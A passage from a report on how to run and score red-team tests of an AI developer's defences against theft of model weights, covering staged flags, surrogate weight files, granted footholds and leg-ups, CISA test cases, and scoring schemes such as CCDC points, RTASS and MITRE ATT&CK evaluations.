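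F3 and F4 involve the real weights, even though the team exfiltrates nothing. If a developer's RAND level bars outsiders from the weights, the developer would have to store and load the surrogate the same way as a real model, and have the outside team prove both flags on the surrogate instead.

Flags F1 to F6 are numbered roughly from the edge of the developer's systems to the outside, but a team doesn't have to go through them in order. It can reach F4 without F3 by reading the weights in a server's memory instead of opening the stored file, and F6 without F5 by sending data out piece by piece instead of staging a complete copy. On the supplier route, F1 and F2 may not apply, because the altered software update runs on the model's servers without a workstation or a login. On the insider route, the insider holds F1 and F2 from the first day. Only F4 (weights in readable form) and F6 (a copy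 somewhere else) mark something a thief needs on all three routes.

F1 is the weakest of the six flags by this measure, but it is worth keeping because it marks the start of the workstation route, so an assessor can time the rest. When the control team provides the workstation, as in the twelve-week test, the report should list F1 as given rather than reached.

In that test, the team was given F1, reached F2 and F4, did not attempt F3, and had not reached F5 or F6 when time ran out. Suppose the plan had allowed until week four for F2, week eight for F4 and week eleven for F6, with the final week for withdrawal. The team reached F4 in week ten, two weeks late, and had almost no time to try the last two flags, so its failure to reach them is not evidence that the developer can stop a transfer.

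### How a surrogate can mislead

F5 and F6 are evidence about a real theft only if the surrogate was as hard to move as the weights would have been, and this condition can fail in several ways.

A small surrogate is easier to move. A 1-gigabyte file gets through the developer's capped link in about a week, so a team could reach F6 even when the real theft was far from possible. A full-size file of zeros is also too easy to move, because the team can compress it to almost nothing before sending it.

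A thief can shrink real weights by storing them less precisely but can't compress random data, so a full terabyte of random data would be harder to steal than the weights. A fair surrogate would match the weights' effective size, which is about 100 gigabytes for the invented developer.

Only about 1.9 gigabytes of that could have left through the capped link in the two weeks after the team reached F4. A much smaller surrogate would let the team finish, but the test would no longer show whether defenders would notice and stop a large transfer. SpecterOps describes testing this as a purpose in its own right, and gives the example of a team that removes a large volume of data from a sensitive system to put the response under pressure. The control team would do better to keep the realistic size and record how many gigabytes arrived.

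The surrogate must also have the same protection as the weights. If the developer keeps it in ordinary storage or leaves out the key service, the team gets past defences that a thief would never meet. Ideally, the surrogate sits in the same storage under the same access rules, the same key service encrypts it, and one of the servers that run the model loads it into memory. This ties up expensive hardware for the whole test. It is cheaper to prove F4 on the real weights and then have the team move a surrogate from that same server. If the surrogate starts anywhere else, the assessor must argue separately that the team could have made the same transfer from where it read the weights.

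Defenders who know about the surrogate can distort the result in either direction. The European Commission warns that security staff who know of a test are likely to be more alert than usual, which alters the outcome. These defenders might watch the file because they know the red team wants it, or ignore an alarm about it because they know it is harmless. The surrogate is hard to keep secret because somebody has to put 100 gigabytes into a closely watched system, and the people who normally do so may belong to the blue team. The control team can have the file added through the usual process for a new model, with an ordinary name and owner, so that nothing in the logs sets it apart.

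The red team, by contrast, has to know which file is the surrogate, or it might remove the real weights by mistake. A surrogate therefore cannot test whether the team could work out which of the developer's many files is worth stealing. If the developer counts on the weights being hard to find, the team should have to locate the real file for F3 before anyone tells it where the surrogate is.

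## Starting from a granted foothold and helping a stalled team

In the twelve-week test at the invented developer, the control team gave the red team flag F1, the foothold on an employee's workstation, on the first day. Testers call this an assumed-breach test. If the red team gets stuck later, the control team can also give it a leg-up. Both kinds of help let a test reach stages the red team might otherwise never get to. But some flags on the score sheet then come from the control team, and those flags provide no evidence about the defences the red team would have had to get past to earn them.

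### What the control team can grant

A foothold can be anything from a locked laptop to an administrator's account. Norges Bank, Norway's central bank, runs its own version of TIBER-EU. Its *TIBER-NO Leg-Up Guidance* (2023) lists the usual options: a company computer, an ordinary account, a highly privileged account, or an implant. An implant is a small device with its own connection to the testers, which someone on the control team plugs into the internal network.

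Each option stands for a different attacker and leaves different defences untested. At the invented developer, the choices might look like this.

| What the red team starts with | Attacker it stands for | What the test cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| A locked company laptop | A thief who stole one | How easily someone could steal a laptop |
| A program running on an ordinary workstation | An outsider who tricked an employee | Whether email filters and staff would have stopped the trick |
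| An implant in the office network | An intruder, or a bribed cleaner | Whether guards and locks would have kept the device out |
| An engineer's account in the research cluster | A disloyal engineer | Anything about the office network, or about how the developer vets engineers |
| A program on a server that runs the model | A compromised supplier | Whether the developer checks its suppliers' updates |

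The scenarios in the last two rows skip most of the attack chain. Norges Bank considers such insider scenarios no less valid than attacks from outside, and notes that a compromised-supplier scenario may require a highly privileged account from the start.

Under TIBER-EU, the control team decides what to grant and the authority overseeing the test has to approve it. An AI developer needs a similar check, because a developer that wants a good result has a reason to pick a workstation that gives no route to anything important, and a red team paid for success has a reason to ask for the engineer's. The test plan should specify which attacker the foothold represents and how that attacker would have gained it, and someone outside both teams should agree.

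### The case for starting inside

SpecterOps' *How We Think about Red Teaming* (2026) explains why the company starts every red-team engagement from an assumed breach. Attempts to get in "can consume a significant portion of an engagement" and leave less time to find out what an attacker could do once inside. SpecterOps assumes attackers will eventually get in, and tests entry only if the client mainly wants to know its exposure from outside. The blue team still doesn't know about the test.

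SpecterOps gives no figures for how long entry takes, but *Leg-ups in TIBER testing*, by testers at another security company, mnemonic, does. It allows a red team four to six weeks to carry out each scenario, compared with six months to two years for an advanced attacker. In one recent test, the mnemonic team spent weeks looking for a way in through a handful of public web servers and found nothing it could use.

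There is a better argument for granting a foothold when the exercise tests weight protection. A developer that claims SL3 or above is claiming that each of its independent layers would hold on its own. The only way to test that claim is to start the red team past the other layers. The developer can't object that no attacker would get that far, because it has claimed that the layer would hold if one did.

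In the case of the web servers, the control team eventually installed the testers' program on one of them. mnemonic defends this kind of help, which many people first see as cheating, on the grounds that a TIBER test exists to teach the organisation as much as possible and doesn't have to prove that the testers are world-class at finding unknown flaws. The organisation learned more from seeing what an intruder could do with that server than it would have from several more weeks of failed attempts.

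This reply works when the aim is to learn, but it needs an addition when the test must end in a verdict. A test from a granted foothold supports the conditional claim that an attacker who has this foothold can get this far. The developer can dispute that anyone would obtain the foothold, but it needs evidence, such as a separate test of entry. It can't use the team's help at the beginning as a reason to dismiss the rest of the result.

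### How a leg-up works

Norges Bank recognises three reasons for giving a red team a leg-up: the team has less time than a real attacker, fewer resources, or stricter ethics. mnemonic adds a fourth, the risk of damaging live systems or exposing the test. In all four cases, the leg-up compensates for a handicap. The ECB also allows one when the team lacks knowledge of the business, or when the organisation "has been successful in protecting itself".

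That last reason is different because the team is stuck on a defence that works. The control team lets the red team past so that the rest of the chain gets tested too, but the assessor has to know about the help, since the failed attempt counts in the developer's favour. Norges Bank makes a similar distinction in an example where a member of the control team plays the gullible employee and opens the red team's file. This is allowed only if phishing failed because too few people responded, not because a technical control blocked the file.

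The control team can give three types of leg-up: information, such as the addresses of the target systems; help with a task, such as plugging in a device; and access to an account or a machine.

The red team proposes possible leg-ups in its test plan, before the attack starts. For each one, the ECB wants the plan to state what the help is, who will grant it, by when, and by what procedure. Norges Bank adds to this list the condition that must be met before the team can ask for the help. At the invented developer, an entry might read: "If the team has tried for at least two weeks and has not reached F2 by the end of week four, the head of the control team will give it an ordinary research account within three days." Accounts and devices can take weeks to arrange, according to mnemonic, so the control team has to start preparing early.

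When the red team gets stuck, it meets the control team and the overseeing authority. mnemonic's testers explain what is blocking them, why a real attacker could get past it, and what the organisation would learn if they could continue. Under the ECB's guidance, there must also be no other reasonable way forward. The control team and the authority must both agree to any leg-up, including one that nobody foresaw.

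For the final report, mnemonic gives each leg-up a code and records the reason, the type, what it compensates for, the condition for granting it, and whether the team received it. A team can't use a leg-up for one scenario in another, even if both have the same obstacle. Otherwise, a team could be scored as reaching F2 from a workstation when it had used an account it received in the insider scenario.

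Norges Bank limits the help a control team can give. The team may not switch off security controls, because the test would no longer reflect the organisation's real defences. It also may not give direct access to a flag, except for intermediate or less valuable flags that leave something to test. Under that rule, the invented developer's control team could grant any flag from F1 to F5 but not F6, which is reached when the surrogate file arrives outside.

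Agreed deadlines can weaken effort, because a team that knows it will be given an account in week five has less reason to work hard for one in week four. Tying part of the team's pay to success, as Nevo suggests, could make this worse if the team earns as much for a flag it reaches with help as for one it reaches unaided. The developer could pay a bonus only for unaided flags, and ask for a log of what the team tried before each request for help.

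### The smallest help that works

mnemonic's main rule is to give the least help that gets the scenario moving again. It prefers information to assistance, and assistance to access. The reason is that every stage involves several defences, and a smaller leg-up leaves more of them in play.

In one of its tests, the target was a custom application that the testers could find almost nothing about. They searched for its location on the network before asking for it, to give the blue team a fair chance to notice the search. In another case, the testers controlled a server that certain administrators occasionally used, but they could not wait for one to log in. The control team had an administrator with the same rights do so. The testers still had to take over that person's access, which left the traces that defenders would see in a real attack and that would have been missing if the testers had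 been given a password.

Suppose the invented developer's red team is inside the research cluster but can't get at the encrypted weight file. The control team could tell it which storage system to look at, have a storage administrator log in to a machine the team already controls, or give it an account that can read the file. The red team would still have to get past the access rules without anyone noticing if it got the first kind of help, but not if it got the third.

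The smallest amount of help may not be enough. With the web servers, mnemonic first asked for information about them, got it, and was still stuck. It then asked the control team to install its program, so the test used up more time before the team got in. With only a few weeks left, a control team may do better to skip a step and give more help at once, as long as the record shows how much of the stage it gave away.

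### Scoring a stage that the team did not win

When the control team helps the red team past a stage, the red team's later progress is evidence of how the remaining stages hold up against an attacker who already has what the control team provided. The granted stage itself is recorded as untested, not as a pass or a fail for the developer, because the red team was neither stopped by the defences there nor got past them on its own.

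Often, though, the red team has tried the stage before getting help. That attempt is a separate result, and the assessor should record how long it lasted and why it ended. For example, "tried for four weeks, stopped by the access rules, then granted" gives the reader evidence that the access rules work, while "granted" alone gives no evidence either way.

Information leg-ups are harder to classify, since the team may have done most of the work. It is safest to apply the same rule and not count the flag as reached unaided. The record can still list the defences the team got past by itself, and the developer should act on those findings.

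Three versions of the test at the invented developer show the difference this makes. In the first, the red team starts outside and gets no help. In the second, which is the test described earlier, the control team grants F1. In the third, the control team grants F1 and later F3, an account that can read the encrypted weights.

| Flag | Full chain, no help | F1 granted | F1 granted, leg-up to F3 |
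|---|---|---|---|
| F1: foothold on a workstation | Reached in week 5 | Untested | Untested |
| F2: access to the research cluster | Reached in week 9 | Reached | Reached in week 3 |
| F3: encrypted weights readable | Tried for three weeks, not reached | Not attempted | Tried for four weeks, not reached, then granted |
| F4: decrypted weights readable | Tried for three weeks, not reached | Reached in week 10 | Tried for four weeks, not reached; reached in week 9 after the leg-up |
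| F5: surrogate staged for transfer | Not attempted | Not reached, almost no time left | Reached in week 10 after the leg-up |
| F6: surrogate received outside | Not attempted | Not reached, almost no time left | Not reached; 1.9 of 100 gigabytes had left when time ran out |

Only the first team showed that an outsider could get into the research cluster, yet ranking the teams by furthest flag alone would put it last and the third team first. The first team spent five of its twelve weeks on entry and had three left for F3 and F4, which is too little time to conclude that those defences would hold for long.

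The third team's result for F4 needs the most careful interpretation. The team first spent four weeks trying and failing to read the weights in the memory of the servers that run the model, a route that doesn't require F3. Without that attempt, the leg-up would not have been justified, because the team would still have had another reasonable way forward. The team then received the account, and within two weeks it had obtained the decryption key and could read the weights. So the servers withstood the attack, but the key service failed against an attacker who could already read the encrypted file. The test did not show that someone can get from a workstation to the weights in nine weeks.

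None of these tests covers the whole theft, so to estimate the chance of a complete theft, the assessor has to combine results from several tests stage by stage. This is possible only if each test's record shows which stages the team completed on its own.

### What happened in CISA's assessments

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) sends red teams to government bodies and operators of critical infrastructure, and publishes anonymised accounts of some of the tests. Four of its advisories, AA23-059A, AA24-193A, AA24-326A and AA26-237A, cover five organisations. The targets were usually what CISA calls sensitive business systems. Every row below includes control of the domain, which means a domain administrator's power over the office network.

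| Organisation and advisory | Where the team started | How far it got | What stopped it | Did time run out? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure operator, tested in 2022 (AA23-059A) | Outside | The domain, and workstations next to both target systems | A second login check at one target | Yes, at both targets |
| Federal agency, tested in 2023 (AA24-193A) | Outside | The domain, its most critical systems, and a partner organisation | Missing passwords on one route; another route worked | No |
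| Infrastructure operator, published in 2024 (AA24-326A) | Outside | The domain, several sensitive systems, and an operators' control screen | No path to the industrial equipment | Partly; it left the control screen alone |
| Government services body, published in 2026 (AA26-237A) | Outside | The domain, sensitive systems and cloud services | No effective response from defenders | Not before it reached those systems |
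| Water utility, published in 2026 (AA26-237A) | Outside, then a granted foothold inside | The domain, sensitive systems and cloud services | Defenders, at entry only | Not before it reached those systems |

These are a few cases that CISA chose to publish, and none of the organisations is known to be an AI developer, so we can't use them to estimate how often attempts to steal model weights would succeed. They are more useful as examples of how real tests end.

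The 2022 test is the closest to the invented developer's. CISA (2023) reports that the team had three months, got in through deceptive emails, and gained control of three workstations next to its two targets. A request for an extra passcode kept it out of one target, and the test phase ended before the team could try to get around this. The team had what CISA calls a "seemingly viable plan" for reaching the other target, but no time to carry it out. An assessor should record both targets as not reached and include the plan only as the team's opinion, because nobody knows whether it would have worked.

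Despite this shortage of time, CISA's team could test a late stage of the attack without first completing the earlier ones, much as an assumed-breach test does. In a second phase, the team set off 13 deliberate events to see whether anyone would react, and only three got a reaction. One that didn't was the transfer of 1 gigabyte of mock sensitive data to an outside system. The transfer result applies to the machine the data left from. It doesn't show that the team could have moved anything out of the two targets, which it never entered.

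The federal agency's case (CISA, 2024) is a good argument for waiting before granting a leg-up. The team had fully taken over one part of the network but lacked the credentials to cross into the Windows part. A control team could have supplied a password at that point. Instead, the testers got into the Windows part separately by phishing, and later used credentials from there to prove the crossing was possible. With a leg-up, the agency would have learned about the crossing sooner but might never have discovered the second way in. The team also had five months for this phase, far more than most clients will pay for, and the defenders didn't detect the team in that time.

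CISA's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience* (2024), released in November of that year, describes a case in which both sides received help. The red team had found a way in that was so easy to use that it reported the flaw to the organisation. The defenders then started looking for intruders, found much of the team's activity, and cut off its access until it held only four machines. They responded well, but they had received a warning that no real attacker would have given, so the exercise did not test whether they would have noticed the intrusion on their own.

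Eventually, the red team and the organisation's contacts agreed that the defenders would stand down, reporting what they saw but no longer blocking it. This was in effect a large leg-up, though CISA doesn't call it one, because it suspended the organisation's response. From then on, the team's progress was evidence about access controls and detection, but not about whether defenders could remove an intruder.

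The two newest cases come from tests that CISA ran at the same time with nearly identical methods. eWeek's *CISA Red Team Tests Expose Cloud and Identity Gaps in Critical Infrastructure* (2026) reports that three employees of the water utility clicked on malicious links. Defenders isolated the three workstations after about ten, two and twenty minutes, which ended the team's access. CISA then switched to an assumed breach, in which the utility's IT staff ran the team's program on a chosen machine, and the team went on to take over the domain. Bennet (2026), in *CISA Rolls Out Red Team Advisory to Sharpen Cyber Defense Practices*, adds that the defenders also caught part of this later activity.

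If CISA had stopped when the defenders threw it out, the utility would have had an excellent result and no idea that a single compromised machine could lead to control of everything. Of the five cases, this one best supports SpecterOps's position. But a team that followed SpecterOps's approach and started inside would never have seen how fast the utility's defenders react to a break-in. A developer with enough resources should follow CISA's example and have the red team try to break in before it is granted a foothold.

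### How help distorts a test

A foothold can be more privileged than anyone intended. In CISA's 2022 test, several ordinary user accounts turned out to have administrator rights on important servers. Finding such rights on a real employee's account reveals a genuine weakness. But if the control team created the account for the test and gave it too many rights by mistake, any progress the red team makes using those extra rights doesn't reflect a real weakness. The control team should compare the account with those of several real employees in the same job, and check before the test which flags its holder could claim on the first day.

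Help can also alert defenders to the test. Norges Bank warns against opening an account in a tester's real name, because a quick internet search will show that this person works in security. Sending a laptop to the red team's business address is just as revealing. If the control team requests several accounts with the same rights on the same day, a defender who discovers one will quickly find the others. Norges Bank recommends using ordinary names, following the normal procedure for new staff, and requesting accounts at different times. It also suggests reactivating the account of someone who has just left.

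An account that looks artificial can help the red team, because defenders may take it for a routine test account and watch it less closely. Whether it helps or hurts, the detection results are unreliable from the moment the blue team notices the account, so the control team should try to establish when that happened.

Results are probably most often distorted after the test, when someone summarises them and leaves out the condition. Starks (2026) reported the water utility's test under the headline *Water sector passes, government sector fails attempts to spot and halt simulated CISA attack*. A day later, Paganini (2026) used the headline *CISA Red Team Fully Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs*, and one of the two was the same utility. The first headline is right about entry and the second about what followed the granted foothold, but a reader who sees only one of them will be misled.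 WaterISAC, the water sector's information-sharing body, called the results encouraging in *CISA’s Red Team Advisory Puts a Water Utility Under the Microscope* (2026) and also reported that the team eventually gained full control.

FedScoop's *Can government and industry prove they're ready for a cyberattack?* recommends that reports identify the systems tested, the dates, and what was out of scope. That is sensible, but a section on scope won't help if people quote only the main finding. The starting condition has to be in the same sentence as the result: "Starting from a workstation that the control team supplied, the red team could read the decrypted weights by week ten." The next sentence should say that nobody tested whether an outsider could take over such a workstation.

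## Turning the stages reached into a score

The record of a red-team test can run to many pages, and a board member or a regulator will often want a single number. The four common choices are the deepest stage the team reached, the number of flags it captured, a weighted total of points, and the share of the team's techniques that succeeded or that the defenders detected. The choice of method can change which of two tests appears to have gone worse for the developer.

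Two tests at the invented developer are scored on F1 to F4 only. In the first, an outside team takes over a workstation (F1), gets into the research cluster (F2) and reads the encrypted weight file (F3), but never obtains the key. In the second, a team plays a disloyal engineer. The control team grants it F1 and F2, so it earns nothing for those stages. It then skips F3 and reads the decrypted weights from a server's memory (F4).

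In the formulas below, *xᵢ* is 1 if the team reached flag *i* on its own and 0 if it didn't, and *wᵢ* is that flag's point value. The blue team detected *d* of the *n* techniques the team used. The four flags are worth 10, 20, 30 and 60 points.

| Method | Formula | Outsider (F1, F2, F3) | Insider (F4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deepest stage | The largest *i* with *xᵢ* = 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Number of flags | Σ*xᵢ* | 3 | 1 |
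| Weighted points | Σ*wᵢxᵢ* | 10 + 20 + 30 = 60 | 60 |
| Share of techniques detected | *d*/*n* | 12 of 20, or 60% | 1 of 4, or 25% |

The insider reached a deeper stage and was harder to detect, while the outsider captured more flags, and they tie on points. Only the insider could read the weights, so a developer that wants to keep its weights secret should worry more about the insider's result.

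### The deepest stage and the number of flags

The deepest stage reached is the simplest score and often the most informative. The Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition (CCDC), the main American contest for student defenders, uses it within a single attack. Student teams run a small company's network and lose points when professional testers attack it successfully. According to National CyberWatch Center's *Preparing for the Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition (CCDC)*, a red team that gains an ordinary account and then an administrator's account in the same attack scores only for the administrator's. This works because an administrator can do everything an ordinary user can. On the way to model weights, a later flag doesn't always include the earlier ones. The insider who reads the weights in memory may be unable to open the stored file, so the developer can't tell from a score of 4 whether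 its storage is secure.

A score based on the deepest stage reached also doesn't show how many separate routes led to it. A team that finds three routes into the research cluster scores 2, the same as a team that finds one, although the developer has more to repair in the first case.

Iowa State University's contests count flags. Under ISEAGE's *Competition Scoring Guide*, a flag shows that an attacker could read, write or modify important data on a server. The defenders start with full credit and lose 100 points each time the red team captures or plants a flag. They can earn back up to 50 of those points by explaining how the attacker got in and how they will prevent it from happening again.

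Equal values are reasonable if the flags sit on separate servers of similar importance. They make less sense along an attack chain, where some flags matter only because they lead to others. With equal values, an insider who steals the surrogate weights by reaching F4 and F6 has two flags and scores lower than the outsider in the table, who has three flags but only a file that nobody can read.

Andreolini, Colacino and colleagues (2020), in *A Framework for the Evaluation of Trainee Performance in Cyber Range Exercises*, object to goal counting for another reason. A display of completed goals doesn't show whether an attack was fast and stealthy or succeeded after many noisy attempts or by luck. They record a trainee's actions as a graph and compare it with a graph of the ideal solution. Their simplest score is 1/*l*, where *l* is the number of steps on the shortest path from start to finish,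 so a trainee who needs three steps scores 1/3.

Giving zero to anyone who doesn't finish may suit a classroom exercise with a known solution, but both teams in the table would score zero. Andreolini and colleagues don't propose this score for every purpose. They use four scores for three trainees in three exercises because no single score captures every ability. Their criticism still matters for a weight-protection test, since each failed attempt gives the defenders another chance to notice. An assessor who reports the deepest flag should also report how long the team took and when the blue team first detected it.

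### Points by level of compromise

Weighted scoring gives more points for serious results, which is meant to correct the main fault of a flag count. National CCDC's *Rules and Requirements* (2025), which govern the 2026 season, deduct points for successful red-team attacks but don't specify how many. National CyberWatch Center's guide reproduces the deductions from the 2012 Mid-Atlantic regional contest.

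| What the red team obtained | Points the defenders lost |
|---|---|
| Administrator access to a system | 100 |
| Ordinary user access to a system | 25 |
| User names and passwords, encrypted or not | 50 |
| One or more sensitive files | 25 |
| Customers' credit card numbers | 50 |
| Customers' names, addresses and card numbers | 200 |
| Encrypted customer data | 25 |

Some deductions add up, so the defenders lose 150 points for an attack that yields both administrator access and a list of passwords. Three rules limit double counting. The red team can score a given method only once on a given system, only the highest level of account access counts in each attack, and the team can't claim the same access again half an hour later. These rules are worth copying when writing point rules for a company's test, because without them a team can multiply its score by repeating the same attack.

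The contest's values themselves are harder to borrow. In the contest, losing readable customer records counts eight times as much as losing encrypted ones. For the invented developer, F3 and F4 similarly separate encrypted from readable weights, but F4 is worth only twice as much as F3. If the designer used the contest's ratio, F4 would be worth 240 points, and the insider would beat the outsider by 180 instead of tying. There is no way to show that either ratio is correct. The contest's values also imply that ordinary access to eight systems is as bad as losing a complete set of customer records.

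A contest's total score covers much more than security. In the 2026 northeastern regional, half the available points come from keeping services running and half from business tasks, according to NECCDL's *NECCDC 2026 Season Regional Blue Team Packet* (2026). The red team can take away at most half of the possible points. National CyberWatch Center's *2025 Mid-Atlantic Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition Qualifier Team Packet* (2025) gives exploitation and incident response together only 10 to 20 percent. Student defenders could therefore lose every secret on their network and still have a respectable score, provided the attackers left the services running. This is fair in a contest about running a business under attack, but if a developer combined uptime, paperwork and weight protection in one total, high marks for the first two could hide a theft of the weights.

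NATO's Locked Shields, a two-day exercise in which teams defend a fictional country's systems, also combines different kinds of performance into one score. *Design and Implementation of an Availability Scoring System for Cyber Defence Exercises* (Pihelgas, 2020) describes how the organisers measure service availability. A separate scoreboard then combines this result with scores in other categories, such as defence against technical attacks, incident reporting and situation reporting. Someone who sees only the combined score can't tell whether a team defended badly and wrote good reports or did the opposite.

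Many contests give back points for a good incident report, which teaches students to investigate. But a report shouldn't reduce the penalty for F6, the last stage of a weight theft, because it can't recover a readable copy of the weights once it has left.

The northeastern contest deducts 30 points when defenders ask for a server to be rebuilt, and the deduction grows with repeated requests according to the Fibonacci sequence, reaching 150 points for the fifth. When a red team is given a leg-up, marking the granted stage as untested is clearer than deducting points. A deduction would discourage unnecessary requests, but a score of 80 with 30 points deducted would look the same as an unaided 50.

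### RTASS and the effect of averaging

Contests compare many teams that defend identical networks, but a company usually has one red team and one blue team. If an important system is compromised, it may be unclear whether the attack was strong or the defence weak. JD.Army's *Red Team Assessment Scoring System (RTASS)* is an open scheme meant to distinguish the two. An assessor grades 21 factors from 0 to 4, and RTASS converts the grades to scores out of 10. The main formulas follow.

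| Score | How RTASS calculates it |
|---|---|
| Offensive strength (OS) | 2.5 × the average grade for attacker's skill, difficulty, target reach and resistance to tracing |
| Defensive strength (DS) | 2.5 × the average grade for prevention, detection, response and tracing the attacker |
| Vulnerability risk (VR) | 2.5 × the average grade for how easy the worst flaw was to find and exploit, how much harm it could do, and how widely known it was |
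| Enterprise impact (EI) | 2.5 × the average grade for financial, reputational and legal damage |
| Offensive energy | (OS + DS + EI) / 3 |
| Defensive energy | (DS + (10 − VR) + (10 − EI)) / 3 |
| Enterprise risk | ((10 − DS) + VR + EI) / 3 |

A fourth final score, business risk, averages technical impact, enterprise impact and weaknesses in how the business develops and operates its software.

RTASS grades only the critical path, the route that mattered most. The assessor uses the attackers' highest skill level, the lowest level of defence and the most serious flaw on that path. This is sensible because a team that uses one advanced technique and thirty ordinary ones shouldn't score as an ordinary team.

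The averaging is less convincing. "Target reach", the factor closest to a stage score, runs from 0 (basically not achieved) to 4 (fully achieved). Raising it from 0 to 4 while the other grades stay the same adds 2.5 to offensive strength but only 0.83 to offensive energy. The formula for enterprise risk does not include target reach, so a theft raises that score only if the assessor also changes the grades for damage, defence or the flaw.

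Suppose a thief uses an obscure, unpublished flaw to remove a readable copy of the weights just before an otherwise excellent blue team cuts the connection. The assessor gives prevention a 1 and detection, response and tracing a 4 each, so defensive strength is 8.1. The flaw gets 1 for ease of discovery, 1 for ease of exploitation, 4 for harm and 0 for publicity, so vulnerability risk is 3.75. All three kinds of damage get a 4, so enterprise impact is 10. Enterprise risk is then 5.2, which is "Medium" in RTASS. The company has permanently suffered the worst damage on the scale, but the high defensive strength and low vulnerability risk lower the average.

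Defensive energy in this case is 4.8. The formulas for defensive energy and enterprise risk always add up to 10, so a company that reports both is reporting the same result twice.

### Why stage numbers don't add up

RTASS treats each step between grades as equally large, which is a problem in its grades for response time. A response gets 0 if it takes more than three days and 1 if it takes more than 12 hours, and the higher grades are for responses within 12 hours, two hours and 30 minutes. Improving from over three days to 13 hours raises the grade as much as improving from two hours to 30 minutes. At the invented developer, neither improvement matters much if the thief is sending 100 gigabytes through the capped link, which takes two years, and even a 30-minute response may be too slow if the thief is sending a decryption key, which takes less than a second.

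Stage numbers have the same weakness. They put stages in order, like finishing places in a race, but don't measure the distance between them.

This makes averages unreliable. Suppose three red teams reach stages 2, 2 and 4 in one year, and three teams all reach stage 3 the next year. The average rises from 2.7 to 3, so the developer seems to have become less secure. But stage 4 is numbered 4 only because it comes after stage 3. If the designer had numbered it 10, the order would be the same, but the first year's average would be 4.7 and the developer would seem to have become more secure.

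Some summaries don't depend on how the stages are numbered. The share of teams that reached the last stage was one in three in the first year and zero in the second. The median, or middle result, was stage 2 in the first year and stage 3 in the second. The share fell while the median rose because the share measures how often teams complete the chain, and the median measures how far the middle team gets. The share matters more if the last stage is reading the weights.

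Weighted points let the designer choose how large the gaps are, but the result then depends on those choices. The outsider and the insider tie at 60 because F4 is worth as much as F1, F2 and F3 together. If F4 were worth 59 points, the outsider would win, and if it were worth 61, the insider would. Nobody can measure the value of reading model weights precisely enough to justify 61 over 59, so the developer shouldn't draw any conclusion from the ranking.

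One fix is to make each flag worth twice as much as the one before it, so F1 to F6 are worth 10, 20, 40, 80, 160 and 320 points. A later flag then always outweighs all the earlier ones combined, and no two sets of flags have the same total. For example, a score of 100 can only come from F2 and F4. A team with F4 and F6, which mark a completed theft, has 400 of 630 points, or 63 percent. A team with every flag except F6 has 310, or 49 percent. The team that completed the theft correctly scores higher, but the percentages make the difference between a theft and a near miss look modest. The total also gives the same information as a list of the flags, which most people would find easier to read.

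If one team reached every flag that another did and at least one more, it ranks higher under any positive flag values, so the ranking can be trusted. If each team reached a flag that the other didn't, as with the outsider and the insider, the ranking may depend on the values, and the assessor should try several reasonable sets of values before publishing it.

Percentages also depend on what the assessor divides by. In the twelve-week test, the red team was given F1, reached F2 and F4, and never tried F3, so it earned 80 points. That is 67 percent of the 120 points available for the first four flags, 73 percent if the assessor leaves out F1, and 100 percent if the assessor counts only the flags the team tried for.

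### Counting techniques

The fourth method looks at the attacker's individual actions. Its best-known source of data is MITRE's ATT&CK Evaluations, which test security products by imitating the behaviour of known attackers. In the rounds up to 2023, MITRE divided each attack into steps and each step into sub-steps, which were actions that a product might detect. It then categorised each result by how much the product reported: nothing, raw data about the action (telemetry), a general alarm, the attacker's tactic, or the exact technique.

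Technique coverage is the number of sub-steps detected divided by the number tested. The result depends on what counts as a detection. If a product identifies the technique in 60 of 100 sub-steps and only records raw data for the other 40, its vendor can advertise 60 percent coverage, or 100 percent if raw data counts as a detection.

MITRE Engenuity, an offshoot of MITRE, publishes the methods and results of its ATT&CK Evaluations so that customers can judge for themselves which product suits them. Its page for vendors, *Articulate Your Capabilities with ATT&CK Evaluations*, says that the evaluations are not a competitive analysis and that "you will not find scores, rankings, or ratings".

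Vendors claimed perfect scores anyway. After the 2024 round, the market research company Forrester warned customers about these claims in *Don’t Trust Vendor Claims About Getting 100% On The MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations*. It suspected vendors with perfect results of quoting only the favourable parts, using settings that would be unrealistic in a real company, or treating the exercise as a competition. A perfect result isn't desirable, because some of the techniques are often harmless. For example, an administrator may open a command shell on a Unix computer many times a day, and a product that raises an alarm every time has excellent coverage but is a nuisance to work with.

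In past rounds, some products issued thousands of alerts in a single scenario. In 2024, MITRE added harmless background activity, counted false alarms and reported how many alerts each product raised. It also tested protection with short groups of related techniques instead of one long attack. If a product blocks the first action of a long attack, testers can't learn whether it would have blocked later ones. Splitting up the attack solves this, much as granting a foothold does in a red-team test.

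The round that MITRE (2025) published in December imitated a criminal group, Scattered Spider, and a Chinese espionage group, Mustang Panda. For the first time, it included reconnaissance before a break-in and attacks on cloud systems. It also put more emphasis on blocking attackers and on alerts that give defenders useful context. According to Forrester's *MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations Return*, MITRE planned seven protection tests to measure how early a product stopped an attack, for example before the attacker could steal credentials or secure lasting access. One of the seven contained only harmless activity, and three products (from Cybereason, Cynet and Sophos) blocked some of it. MITRE dropped another test, on the manipulation of login systems, because legitimate administration was too hard to tell from an attack.

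These changes bring technique counting closer to stage scoring. Suppose the invented developer's blue team detects 19 of the red team's 20 techniques but doesn't act on them. Coverage is 95 percent, even though the red team reads the weights. If the blue team instead detects the first technique and removes the red team, coverage is 100 percent of the one technique used, or 5 percent of the 20 planned. Reporting that the blue team stopped the attack before F2 is more helpful than either figure.

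Recording only the first detection would still be a mistake. In *Measuring the Success of Your Adversary Simulations*, Lang (2025), a tester at the security company TrustedSec, wants to see several detections along the whole attack path. He doesn't let defenders dismiss the rest of a test by saying that they would have caught the red team at an early step. He also doesn't consider a test a failure just because the team missed all its objectives, as long as the team tested the defences thoroughly. His advice is particularly relevant to a developer that claims several independent layers of protection, because the developer needs to know whether the later layers would detect an intruder that the first one missed.

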